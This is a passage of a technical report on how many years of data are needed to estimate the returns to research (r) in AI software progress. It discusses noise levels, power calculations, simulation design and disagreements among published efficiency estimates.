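Because the term in brackets is squared, doubling the process noise quadruples the number of years needed. Distinguishing a true r of 1.2 from 1 takes 6.25 times as long as distinguishing 1.5 from 1. If shocks correct themselves, the exponent is 2/3 instead of 2, and the 6.25 falls to 1.8.

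| Source of error | Size of the error in r | Doubling the years divides it by | Halving input growth multiplies the years needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent shocks | σ/(g_I·√T) | 1.4 | 4 |
| Measurement noise | m·√12/(g_I·T^1.5) | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Self-correcting shocks, long series | σ·√12/(λ·g_I²·T^1.5) | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Systematic error of b a year | b/g_I | 1 | – |

The exponent of 2/3 also appears in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which models research that AI has already taken over. Ideas arrive one at a time, at a constant average rate if r is 1 and at a rising rate if r is above 1. Each idea raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, which is proportional to r − 1. An observer has to decide whether the rate is constant or rising after seeing a fixed number of ideas. When ℓ is small, the number needed scales as ℓ^(−2/3). The evidence grows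 with the cube of the number of ideas, just as the precision of a fitted trend grows with the cube of the number of years.

Li and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of ideas is enough to detect every r above 1. Similarly, T in the years formula grows without limit as r approaches 1. Their experiment deliberately makes detection easier, because the observer knows the initial rate and the size of the possible acceleration, and sees every idea as it arrives. Nobody has a record like that of human-led AI research.

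### Why input growth matters more than the calendar

The column on input growth follows from another way to write the standard error of r for permanent shocks, σ√T/(g_I·T), which is the luck accumulated over the period divided by the total growth of log input. A large change in research input makes the estimate of r more precise, while time mostly adds noise. A thousandfold rise in input over 10 years gives half the standard error of the same rise over 40 years.

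When shocks are self-correcting, faster input growth also raises κ, so lucky leads fade sooner. This is why g_I enters that formula squared. Halving g_I therefore multiplies the years needed by 4^(2/3), or about 2.5.

These multiples assume that σ stays the same when research slows. In the noisy version of the Jones law that Erdil and colleagues use for the AI fields, the yearly variance of the shocks is proportional to the pace of progress, so slower progress comes with smaller shocks. Halving g_I then doubles the years needed, whether shocks are permanent or self-correcting (own calculation). Under this model, the standard error depends only on how many times research input has doubled, not on how many years that took.

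*Efficiency vs Capability* puts the current growth of research staff at leading AI companies at 0.86 a year, with a range from 0.64 to 1.15. With σ fixed and shocks permanent, the low end of that range requires 3.2 times as many years of data as the high end (own calculation). If input stopped growing, more years of data would help measure β by showing how quickly progress slows under constant effort. They would add almost no information about λ, so r could not be pinned down however long the series became.

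## How noisy are the series, and how many years does that imply?

The number of years needed depends on σ, the size of the real ups and downs in yearly progress. None of the studies discussed so far reports a σ for AI software. Their confidence intervals for efficiency growth convert into values of σ between about 0.3 and 1.4, though much of the intervals' width comes from sources other than these ups and downs. If shocks are permanent and research input keeps growing as it has recently, distinguishing a true r of 1.2 from 1 takes about six years of data with a σ of 0.2, 37 years with 0.5 and 148 years with 1. These totals include the years already observed. All the conversions and year counts in this section are this report's own calculations.

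### From an interval to a noise level

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the most widely used interval. Using data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that training efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Dividing ln 2 by each doubling time in years gives a growth rate of 0.99 a year, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.85. A 95 per cent interval spans 3.92 standard errors, and this one is 1.27 wide, so the standard error is 0.32. If permanent shocks were the only source of error, the standard error would equal σ/√T. With T = 11 years, σ would be 0.32 × √11, or about 1.1.

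The table applies the same steps to other estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects the intervals for computer vision and for the cost of running models, among others. The cost series tracks how fast the price of a fixed score on a science test fell, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The last two rows come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and estimates how much training compute each step on the scale is worth. For those rows, I assume the record of leading models covers four years.

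| Measure | Years of data | Growth of log A a year | Standard error | σ if luck were the only source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, training | 11 | 0.99 (0.58 to 1.85) | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| Computer vision, training | 10 | 0.92 (0.33 to 2.08) | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Cost of running models | 1.6 | 1.17 (0.43 to 1.91, a 90% interval) | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Combined benchmarks, most capable models | 4 (assumed) | 0.99 (0.10 to 1.87) | 0.45 | 0.9 |
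| Combined benchmarks, models with the best algorithms | 4 (assumed) | 1.25 (0.96 to 1.57) | 0.16 | 0.3 |

Taken at face value, a σ of 1.1 would mean that distinguishing an r of 1.2 from 1 takes about 170 years. But the interval behind that figure mostly reflects how hard it is to separate better software from bigger training runs, since both grew at the same time. It doesn't measure random variation from year to year, because the 2024 estimate treated software progress as exponential growth that depends only on the date, as Anson Ho, who worked on the estimate, explains in an essay for Epoch AI.

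The model also assumed that every company had equally good software at any date. Ho calls this clearly false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting it could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. Such an error would affect every year in the same direction.

The interval has also widened since 2024. With updated data, the essay gives a central estimate of threefold growth a year and a 95 per cent interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, about three times as wide as the original on the log scale. If luck were the main source of error, more data should normally have narrowed the interval. Ho's own best guess is tenfold growth a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. That guess is a judgement about all these problems together, so converting it into a σ would make no sense.

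The last two rows of the table show most clearly how much of the width comes from modelling. Both use the same collection of models and the same conversion from capability to compute. They differ only in whether the leading models are those with the highest capability or those with the best algorithms for their training compute. This choice changes the implied σ from 0.9 to 0.3, although the luck in the underlying research was the same.

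The conversion is another source of error. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, assuming that models in a family differ in compute but not in training method. Efficiency grows fourfold a year if the conversion is based on one family and 20-fold if it is based on another. Any error in the conversion affects every year, so a longer series won't correct it.

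### The gaps between successive models

The scores of individual models are a more direct way to measure the noise. Ho and colleagues list the capability scores of 17 well-known models, nine of which scored higher than every earlier model on the list. The first of these nine is GPT-4, released in March 2023 with a score of 1.60, and the last is GPT-5, released in August 2025 with 2.65. The average rise was 0.44 a year.

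The rise was very uneven. Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year after GPT-4 and scored only 0.07 higher. In September 2024, o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.35 above a model released 12 weeks earlier. If every deviation from the average rise is a permanent shock, the eight steps give a σ of 0.27 capability units. In Ho and colleagues' main conversion, 0.168 units equals one log unit of training compute, so σ is about 1.6 in log efficiency. The slow year after GPT-4 and the jump to o1-mini account for 80 per cent of the variance.

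This figure is too high for r, because the scores also reflect how much compute went into each model. A company that trains an unusually large model raises the top score without improving its software, and the next few models seem to show little progress. Random error in the scores also raises the figure. In their simulations, Ho and colleagues give each model's capability a random error of 0.05 units, which is 0.3 log units of efficiency. Allowing for an error of that size reduces σ from 1.6 to about 1.2.

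Differences between companies, and between models from the same company, add more noise. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds large variation in performance among models from the same developer, partly because the outcome of training is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give an extreme example in which GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. This gap of 1.6 log units between two companies' models belongs with measurement noise, because treating it as a trend would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5 to the power of 12 a year.

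Measurement noise matters less than its size suggests, because its effect on the estimate of r shrinks quickly as years of data are added. With one reading a year and an error of 0.3 log units in each, distinguishing an r of 1.2 from 1 would take about five and a half years, even if research progressed perfectly smoothly. Four independent readings a year would reduce this to less than three and a half years.

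### Small gains and rare leaps

We can also ask what kind of progress would produce a given σ. If gains of a fixed size J (in log units) arrive at random, σ is J divided by the square root of the average number of years between them. If efficiency grows by 1 log unit a year through 25 gains of about 4 per cent each, σ is 0.2. This is the optimistic case, in which many small improvements average out. Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical growth of efficiency as smooth and steady, which fits a low value like this.

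But some gains are much larger. Ho's essay lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved efficiency about tenfold, or 2.3 log units, on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH, which test science and mathematics. If leaps of that size arrived at random once every 20 years on average, they would produce a σ of about 0.5 by themselves. At one every five years, σ would be about 1.

The switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, may have been larger still. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains in log efficiency at 2023 levels of compute. In much smaller training runs, all the tested innovations together gave only about an eightfold gain. The benefit therefore grew as companies scaled up their training runs, which makes it partly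 an effect of compute and not simply of a lucky year.

A σ near 1 is plausible only if it comes mostly from rare leaps, which can make σ large without efficiency ever falling. If shocks were normally distributed, with average growth of 1 and a σ of 1, efficiency would fall in about one year in six. That is hard to believe, because researchers can always go back to last year's methods.

A few quiet years are therefore a poor guide to σ. When Erdil and colleagues excluded Stockfish's 2020 leap from the data they fitted, the noise looked close to a bell curve. An estimate of Stockfish's σ made in 2019 would have been too low, even with years of good data.

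I therefore use three values: 0.2 for steady progress through small gains, 0.5 if there is also a large leap every couple of decades, and 1 if leaps come about every five years. For planning, 0.5 seems the most reasonable, because using 0.2 would mean assuming there won't be another advance like reasoning models.

### The years needed

The next table gives the total years of data needed to reach targets (a) and (b) with 80 per cent power. Research input grows at 1.15 a year, the combined growth of OpenAI's staff and research compute. The table assumes no systematic error and negligible measurement noise.

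| Type of shock | (a) 1.5 from 1, σ = 0.2 | (a) σ = 0.5 | (a) σ = 1 | (b) 1.2 from 1, σ = 0.2 | (b) σ = 0.5 | (b) σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.9 | 5.9 | 24 | 5.9 | 37 | 148 |
| Self-correcting, λ = 1 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 11 |
| Self-correcting, λ = 0.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 13 | 8.4 | 15.5 | 25 |

The formula for self-correcting shocks is meant for series longer than about three years if λ is 1, or about ten years if λ is 0.3. Some entries fall below those limits. For them, the true number of years lies roughly between the entry and the one for permanent shocks, depending on how much we know about where the field started.

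Some of these years have already passed. Company records of research input go back to about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so by December 2026 there could be four years of data. For target (b) with permanent shocks, that would leave two more years if σ is 0.2, 33 if it is 0.5 and 144 if it is 1. With self-correcting shocks and a σ of 0.5, it would leave three more years if λ is 1 and between 11 and 12 if λ is 0.3.

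Four years overstates how much good data there is. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models released since 2024, so the efficiency series is least reliable in its most recent years. The series also cover different periods. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, the data on research staff growth date mostly from late 2022 onward, while the data on the cost of running models cover only April 2024 to November 2025. A ratio of growth rates from different periods is less precise than the formulas assume.

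The table shows that if σ were 0.2 and luck were the only problem, four years of data would give r a standard error of 0.09, more than enough precision to distinguish 1.5 from 1. No published estimate for AI is nearly that precise, so either the noise is larger or something other than luck limits the estimates. The disagreements between measures of efficiency suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

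The noise level affects the answer most. For target (b) with permanent shocks, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the years needed by 6.25, and raising it to 1 multiplies them by 25. The next most important factor is whether shocks are permanent or self-correcting, which matters more when the noise is high. At a σ of 0.2, it changes the answer by only a few years in either direction, but at a σ of 1, the answer is 148 years with permanent shocks and 11 to 25 years with self-correcting ones.

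Other assumptions matter less. Counting only research staff lowers input growth to 0.86 a year, which multiplies the years needed by 1.8 if shocks are permanent and by 1.5 if they correct themselves. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 multiplies the years needed by 2.2 if shocks correct themselves. The true value of r matters as much as the noise does, but it is a fact rather than an assumption. If r is 1.1, the six and 37 years for permanent shocks become 24 and 148.

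### Has anyone published a power analysis?

None of the studies of r discussed here includes a power analysis, a calculation of how much data is needed to tell r from 1. *Efficiency vs Capability* calculates how much knowing efficiency growth exactly would help, but not how many years of data that would take.

The closest evidence comes from a simulation in which Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect a sudden acceleration in capabilities. In one example, they generated 600 simulated models over ten years, with capabilities scattered around a straight line that becomes steeper partway through. When all models accelerated, the method usually detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times its baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

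Two things explain why that result looks so much more encouraging than decades of waiting. First, the method detected acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none, whereas the table above allows a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Second, the simulated trend contains no process noise. Each model's score is a little too high or too low, but the field as a whole never has an unusually good or bad year. With dozens of models a year, the errors in individual scores average out quickly.

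The simulation also tests for a change in the speed of progress, which could increase with r unchanged if companies hired more researchers or bought more chips. When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real data, they found that the slope had risen 1.95-fold from about April 2024, just under their threshold of 2. To learn anything about r from this, we would also need to know how much research input had grown.

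### A test on chess

The Stockfish estimate of r already has a standard error, so we can use it for a check that doesn't require guessing σ. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Distinguishing 0.825 from 1 with 80 per cent power requires a standard error of 0.175/2.80, or 0.0625, so the present error must shrink by a factor of 2.4.

Under the slow rule, in which the error shrinks with the square root of time, this takes 2.4², or 5.8, times as many years of data. Under the fast rule, it takes 2.4^(2/3), or 1.8, times as many. If the existing record counts as ten years, the totals are about 58 and 18 years. If it counts as 11, since the data run from 2013 to 2024, they are 63 and 20. The chess data would therefore settle the question in the 2070s under the slow rule or the early 2030s under the fast one.

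The earlier date is probably too optimistic. Much of the chess estimate's precision comes from ups and downs in testing effort, and these add information only in proportion to time. The fast rule also holds only if lucky leads fade quickly, but Stockfish's leads fade slowly.

Chess takes so long mainly because testing effort has grown by only 23 per cent a year, or 0.21 in log units. Research input in AI has grown more than five times as fast. With permanent shocks, the number of years needed is inversely proportional to the square of that growth rate, so at AI's pace the same noise and the same distance from 1 would require about two years instead of 58. This holds only if the AI record is no noisier than the chess record. Permanent shocks would produce Stockfish's standard error if σ were only about 0.1, which is half the lowest value in the table.

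## What would a simulation show that the formulas miss?

The formulas for the standard error of r assume steady growth in research input, normally distributed shocks of known size and a start near the balanced path. A simulation can drop these assumptions one at a time and count how often a 95 per cent interval contains the true r. US productivity data suggest its most important finding would be that, when research effort and progress rise together, an estimate of r can look precise even though the data barely show that the effort had any effect.

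The design below is this report's own. The figures that go with it come from arithmetic, not from running the code.

### A design that a reader could code

1. Choose the truth. Let r be 1, 1.2 or 1.5, let λ be 0.3 or 1, and set β = λ/r. Let σ be 0.2, 0.5 or 1, the range that seems plausible for AI. If A and I both start at 1, then θ = r·g_I puts the field on its balanced path, and half or double that value starts it off the path.
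2. Draw an input path. In the smooth version, log I rises by 1.15 a year. In the broken version, it rises by 2.3 a year for two years, stays flat for two years, and repeats.
3. Generate efficiency month by month from the noisy Jones law, where Δ is one twelfth of a year and z is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve:

   log A(t+Δ) = log A(t) + θ·A(t)^(−β)·I(t)^λ·Δ + σ·√Δ·z

These shocks correct themselves. For permanent luck, drop the last term and let log θ take a random step of β·σ·√Δ·z each month.
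4. Keep one reading of log A a year, and add a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0 or 0.3.
5. Estimate r and its 95 per cent interval from the same artificial record by each of the four methods described below.
6. Repeat 10,000 times for each combination of settings, with T at 4, 8, 12, 20 and 40 years.

Erdil and colleagues compare the four methods and consider the growth ratio good enough for rough estimates. Linear regression relates the logarithm of each year's growth to log A and log I, and its coefficients give −β and λ. Maximum likelihood finds the values of λ, β, θ and σ that make the data most probable, and works best when data are plentiful and the noise model is right. A Bayesian update is the fallback when data are scarce.

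Two of these methods are hard to use with AI data. Regression takes the logarithm of each year's growth, so it works only if efficiency rises every year. If growth averages 1.4 a year and σ is 1, about 57 per cent of ten-year records contain at least one year of decline (own calculation, assuming permanent bell-shaped shocks). Maximum likelihood estimates four unknowns, so it needs at least four periods of growth. Yearly data since the release of ChatGPT provide only four, which leaves none to test the fit.

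The outputs answer different questions:

| Output for each T | Question |
|---|---|
| Average estimate minus the true r | Is the method biased? |
| Typical width of the 95% interval | How fast does the uncertainty shrink? |
| Share of intervals that contain the true r (coverage) | Is the stated uncertainty honest? |
| Share of intervals that exclude 1 when r is 1.2 or 1.5 | After how many years does power reach 80 per cent? |
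| Share of intervals that exclude 1 when r is exactly 1 | How common are false alarms? |
| Share of runs with no estimate or an unbounded interval | Does the method work at all on so short a record? |

A simulation has its own sampling error. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, calculate that 1,900 repetitions estimate a coverage of 95 per cent with a standard error of half a percentage point. Estimating a share near 50 per cent with the same precision takes 10,000 repetitions. The Bayesian update is slow to compute, so 1,900 repetitions would be a sensible compromise for it.

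Morris and colleagues also recommend including a case with a known answer, to catch mistakes in the code. Setting λ and β to zero gives such a case, because efficiency then grows at an average rate of θ with permanent shocks, whatever researchers do. With θ = 1.38, σ = 0.5 and ten years of smooth input growth, correct code should produce a growth ratio that averages 1.2 with a standard error of 0.14 (own calculation).

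This case also shows that the growth ratio can produce a plausible-looking estimate and interval for r even when research has no effect and r therefore has no meaning.

### Short and noisy records

The power formula treats σ as known, but an analyst has to estimate it from the same few years of data. With yearly readings, the interval must therefore extend 3.18 standard errors on each side after four years and 2.57 after six, rather than 1.96. For a σ of 0.5 and permanent shocks, six years are enough by the formula to distinguish 1.5 from 1 with 80 per cent power, but having to estimate σ reduces the power to about 60 per cent (own calculation). Accurate monthly readings would remove most of this loss of power.

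Measurement noise causes a different problem for regression. If this year's reading of A is too high by chance, growth over the next year will look too slow, as if ideas had suddenly become harder to find. The same problem arises in ecology when researchers test whether animals die faster in crowded populations. According to *Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea*, measurement error makes a simple regression exaggerate the effect of crowding. That effect corresponds to β in the Jones law, so the estimate of β will be too high. Because a smooth trend ties the two exponents together, the estimate of λ will be too high as well. The estimated ratio of the two may still be accurate, but lucky leads in A will seem to fade faster than they do.

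Estimates from short records tend to overstate that speed even without measurement noise. *On Finite Time Span Estimators of Parameters for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes* (2025) studies this bias in the standard model of a series that keeps returning to its mean. For T years of data, a common approximation puts the overestimate at about 2/T a year when the mean is known (own calculation). With λ at 0.3 and input growing at 1.15 a year, the true speed is 0.35, but ten years of data would give an estimate of about 0.55 on average. An analyst would then expect the fast rule for self-correcting shocks to start to apply after about six years, when it actually takes ten.

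Maximum likelihood can allow for measurement noise, but doesn't always succeed. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (*State-space models’ dirty little secrets*, 2016) simulated 200 series of 100 observations at each of seven levels of process noise, with 70 per cent of each deviation remaining at the next observation. They then tried to recover both the parameters and the hidden true series. In 29.6 per cent of the runs, the error in the recovered series was more than 50 per cent larger than it would have been with the correct parameters. The Jones law implies that 70 per cent of each deviation would also remain from one year to the next in AI data if λ is 0.3 (own calculation).

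The failures were most common when measurement noise exceeded process noise, and even 500 observations did not eliminate them. Measurement noise could well exceed process noise in AI data too. If σ is 0.2, a reading error of 0.3 log units is larger than a year's process noise and about five times a month's. Supplying the correct size of the measurement error reduced the failures in Auger-Méthé and colleagues' simulations to 5.0 per cent. The simulation for r should therefore run maximum likelihood twice, once with the measurement error given and once without.

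### When effort and progress rise together

US productivity is the best-documented case in which input and output both follow a smooth trend. Erdil and colleagues used Bloom and colleagues' data for 1948 to 2014. Total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.41 per cent a year, while research input (spending on intellectual property divided by researchers' wages) grew by 5.15 per cent, so the growth ratio is 0.27.

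Because the two series have a correlation of 0.974, one was high relative to the other in hardly any years. As a rule of thumb, the effective number of observations for separating λ from β is the actual number multiplied by one minus the squared correlation, so 67 years of data provide only about three effective observations.

The maximum-likelihood fit puts λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82 and β at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51, so their ratio, r, is 0.245. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 artificial versions of the record, the standard error of r was 17.4. That figure means little, because the estimate of β can fall arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the true standard error of r infinite.

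Six of the 100 refits gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six, the median estimate of r is 0.251 and the standard error is 0.056. As with chess, the errors in λ and β partly cancel in their ratio.

A standard error of 0.056 would meet target (b), the precision needed to tell 1.2 from 1, but that figure assumes λ is positive, which the data only weakly support. A likelihood-ratio test of whether research input affects productivity at all gives a p-value of 0.13, meaning that if it had no effect, chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about 13 per cent of the time. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes research drove US productivity must have other reasons.

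Hardly anyone thinks that training methods would have improved without people working on them, but it is unclear whether a particular series, such as the number of published authors or one company's payroll, measures the effort that mattered. Smooth data provide little evidence on this. If efficiency grows by 1 log unit a year and typically strays from its trend by 0.5 log units, ten years of steadily growing input provide about as much information as 0.3 independent observations (own calculation).

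The same difficulty affects the measurement of A, because training compute grew alongside software. Ho and colleagues tried several ways of separating the two effects. When they estimated the effect of compute from all models together and then attributed the remaining gains to software, they found that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year. When they fitted compute and release date at the same time, their estimate was 20-fold. They point out that the first method overstates the effect of compute, and that the second cannot reliably separate two causes that rise together.

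### Why a break in the trend is worth several smooth years

Suppose r is 1.2 and input grows steadily at 1.15 a year. Efficiency then grows at 1.38 a year on the balanced path, whether λ is 1 or 0.3. Because the average paths are identical, only the speed at which efficiency returns to its path after a chance gain can distinguish the two cases, and that speed is hard to estimate from a short record.

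Now suppose research input stops growing for two years. The Jones law makes progress slow down in both cases, but by different amounts (own calculation):

| Gain in log A | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of steady input growth | 2.76 | 2.76 | 0 |
| First year without input growth | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| Both years without input growth | 1.43 | 2.10 | 0.67 |

If σ is 0.2, random shocks over two years have a standard deviation of at most 0.28, so a gap of 0.67 would be fairly clear evidence, but if σ is 0.5, one such break would not be enough. A sudden rise in input would also help, because the immediate jump in the rate of progress depends only on λ.

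Separating λ from β also improves the estimate of r, because it shows how quickly the field approaches its balanced path and so how far to trust the growth ratio. A break in research effort also tests the input series. If the recorded number of researchers stalls for two years and progress continues at its old pace, the series is probably measuring the wrong thing. The US record is much longer than the chess record but lacks its ups and downs in effort.

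The simulation includes two input paths to show a gain from breaks that the formula for permanent shocks misses. Both paths have the same total growth over any multiple of four years, so the formula gives the growth ratio the same standard error on either path. The gain should appear in the maximum-likelihood and Bayesian results.

A break is informative only if its cause has nothing to do with how research is going. If companies hire more people because they expect a breakthrough, the hiring will seem more productive than it was. The usual remedy is an instrument, something that changes research effort but has no other effect on progress. A delay in connecting a data centre to the power grid might qualify. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for chess and found none they trusted.

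### Noise, leaps and priors

The simulation should also vary how luck enters, because this can change the answer even when the amount of luck in the first year is the same. In one version of the noisy Jones law that Erdil and colleagues describe, each unit of research effort has its own luck, so good and bad luck increasingly cancel out as effort grows. With λ = 0.6, a hundredfold rise in input would reduce the noise in log A to a quarter of its original size (own calculation), making later years much more informative than earlier ones. In another version, all research done at the same time shares the same luck, so the noise never shrinks. Erdil and colleagues find that the choice substantially affects their estimates of λ, β and r.

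Rare leaps mainly affect how often the confidence interval contains the true r. Suppose efficiency is subject to small shocks with a σ of 0.2 and also leaps tenfold once every 20 years on average. About 61 per cent of ten-year records would contain no leap. In those records, the estimate of r would be 0.1 too low on average, but its 95 per cent interval would extend only about 0.11 on either side. The interval would therefore miss the true r more than 40 per cent of the time, instead of the nominal 5 per cent (own calculation, assuming permanent shocks and input growth of 1.15).

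The jumps could be even larger. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues used a family of distributions in which very large jumps are common enough to make the variance infinite. The parameter α measures how heavy the tail is, with 2 for a bell curve and lower values for heavier tails. If α were 1.5 and shocks were permanent, halving the uncertainty in the growth ratio would take eight times as many years, rather than four times as many (own calculation). Current data don't show how heavy the tail is for AI. When Ho and colleagues tested whether the deviations in their benchmark model followed a bell curve, one test found no departure from it, but three others did.

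The prior affects the estimate most when the record is short. Erdil and colleagues' prior for r has a median of 1, so with few data it should pull estimates towards the threshold. False alarms would then be rarer when r is 1, but a true r of 1.5 would be harder to detect. Running the Bayesian update on the same artificial records with two different priors would show how large this effect is. Once a record is long enough that the two priors give nearly the same interval for r, the data rather than the prior determine the result.

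### What the simulation takes for granted

All of these tests assume the model that the programmer has chosen, so they can check an estimator but not the model itself. Erdil and colleagues ran their fitted model of US productivity forward, and the simulated histories looked much like the real one. Yet they could not establish from the real data that research input had any effect, so a realistic-looking simulation is weak evidence for the equation behind it.

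The design above also keeps λ and β constant. Cunningham and colleagues avoid that assumption because shortages of compute, data or human judgement could change how progress responds to effort. If the exponents change when AI takes over research, an estimator could pass every test on simulated data for the human era and still give the wrong r afterwards.

A programmer can build a known fault into a simulation, but has to choose its size. If the recorded growth of efficiency were too high by 0.1 every year, with a σ of 0.5 and permanent shocks, the coverage of the 95 per cent interval would fall from 91 per cent after eight years to 76 per cent after 40 (own calculation). Finding out whether the real error is 0.1, 0.5 or zero would take evidence from outside the simulation.

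## Which errors remain however long the series gets?

Disagreement over how to measure software progress is enough to prevent a precise estimate of r. Published estimates of efficiency growth put r anywhere from about 0.4 to above 3, and more years of the same series would leave most of that gap. Most errors in the measure of research input are smaller. Even an exact value of r would not settle whether progress would accelerate, because nobody knows how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow automated research.

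The conversions to r below are this report's own calculations. Unless another growth rate is given, they divide efficiency growth by 1.15 a year, the combined growth rate of OpenAI's staff and research compute.

### Rival measures of software progress

Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of efficiency growth for recent language models. One is threefold a year for initial training, and the other two are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model. Threefold growth gives an r of 0.96, and tenfold growth gives 2.0. That difference is about twice what a study must be able to detect to meet target (a).

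Other estimates lie well outside that range. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds growth of about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size are held fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gives an estimate at the other extreme in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability.

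| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and model size, Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 0.41 |
| Initial training, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 3-fold | 0.96 |
| Whole development process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.09 |
| Whole development process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Catching up with an existing capability, MIRI | 60-fold | 3.6 |

Part of this spread comes from differences in definition. Gundlach's figure excludes better training data, which may account for most of the gains. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho points out that tenfold growth a year would imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. To Ho, the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large, and he suggests that better data explains much of the rest.

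Catching up with the most capable models can also take less compute than developing them. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of that model's training compute. Distillation requires the stronger model to exist already, so these reductions in compute are weak evidence of how fast the most capable models improve.

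The Jones law doesn't determine which of these measures to use for A. For the feedback loop, the right measure is the one whose growth raises research input proportionally when AI does the research, and none of the estimates in the table measures that directly.

Closer agreement between estimates would not necessarily help either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known figures for how quickly the compute needed for a given performance halves: every 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The corresponding values of r are 0.90, 1.21 and 0.96, which fall on both sides of 1. The six-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, relying on one study from 2024, gives a twofold to sixfold yearly reduction in the compute needed, which puts r between 0.60 and 1.56.

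### Progress that depends on scale

All of these figures are calculated as if an innovation gave the same advantage at any size of training run. The transformer is the main exception, because its advantage over the LSTM grew as runs got larger. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives a factor of about 77.

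A company that kept the same transformer design and bought more chips would therefore show rising efficiency relative to an LSTM. The study works through a case in which each year's transformer is similar to the last but receives more compute. Efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a standard transformer. For the same models, r is 0.42 with the LSTM baseline and zero with the transformer baseline.

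The estimate of r depends almost as much on the size of the training run as on the baseline. Between 2012 and 2023, the innovations in the study raised efficiency about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 calculations. These gains imply an r of 0.64 at the large scale and 0.24 at the small one.

This could make historical estimates of r too high for the case that matters, in which the stock of chips is fixed and gains from scaling up stop. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme with a model in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stops growing in that model, capabilities eventually stop improving, however good the algorithms become. More years of data would not show how close reality is to this extreme if companies keep improving software and buying chips at the same time.

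They also give a reason for optimism. Companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to do large runs. Human or AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that make small runs more effective, as some academic groups do now.

The evidence for scale dependence is also limited. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 calculations, and fewer for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, an improvement that better data explains more easily than scale does.

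### What counts as research

The largest potential error in measuring inputs comes from research done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. Transformers rely on them, but the idea owes much to computer vision, so a count of language-research papers misses some of the work behind it. A series based on one company's staff and compute also leaves out academic research.

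Leaving out research done outside the leading companies probably makes r look too low, because that research has grown more slowly. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research and engineering staff across the sector grow by about 23 per cent a year, or 0.21 in log units, compared with 0.86 at the leading companies. The paper's r of 1.07 is based only on staff at the leading companies. If research elsewhere has half the weight, r rises to 1.7, and if the sector-wide growth rate is the right one, r is 4.4.

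The true weight of outside research is unknown. Ho and Whitfill mention the counterargument that outside ideas may be less useful because they often fail at the scale of the largest models. A longer series would not reveal the weight unless outside and company research grew at noticeably different rates at different times.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses company headcounts that don't separate researchers from operations and product staff. This affects the estimate of r only if researchers' share of staff changes. If that share fell from 60 to 40 per cent over three years, the growth rate of research staff would have been 0.135 a year lower than that of total staff, and an estimated r of 1.07 should have been 1.27.

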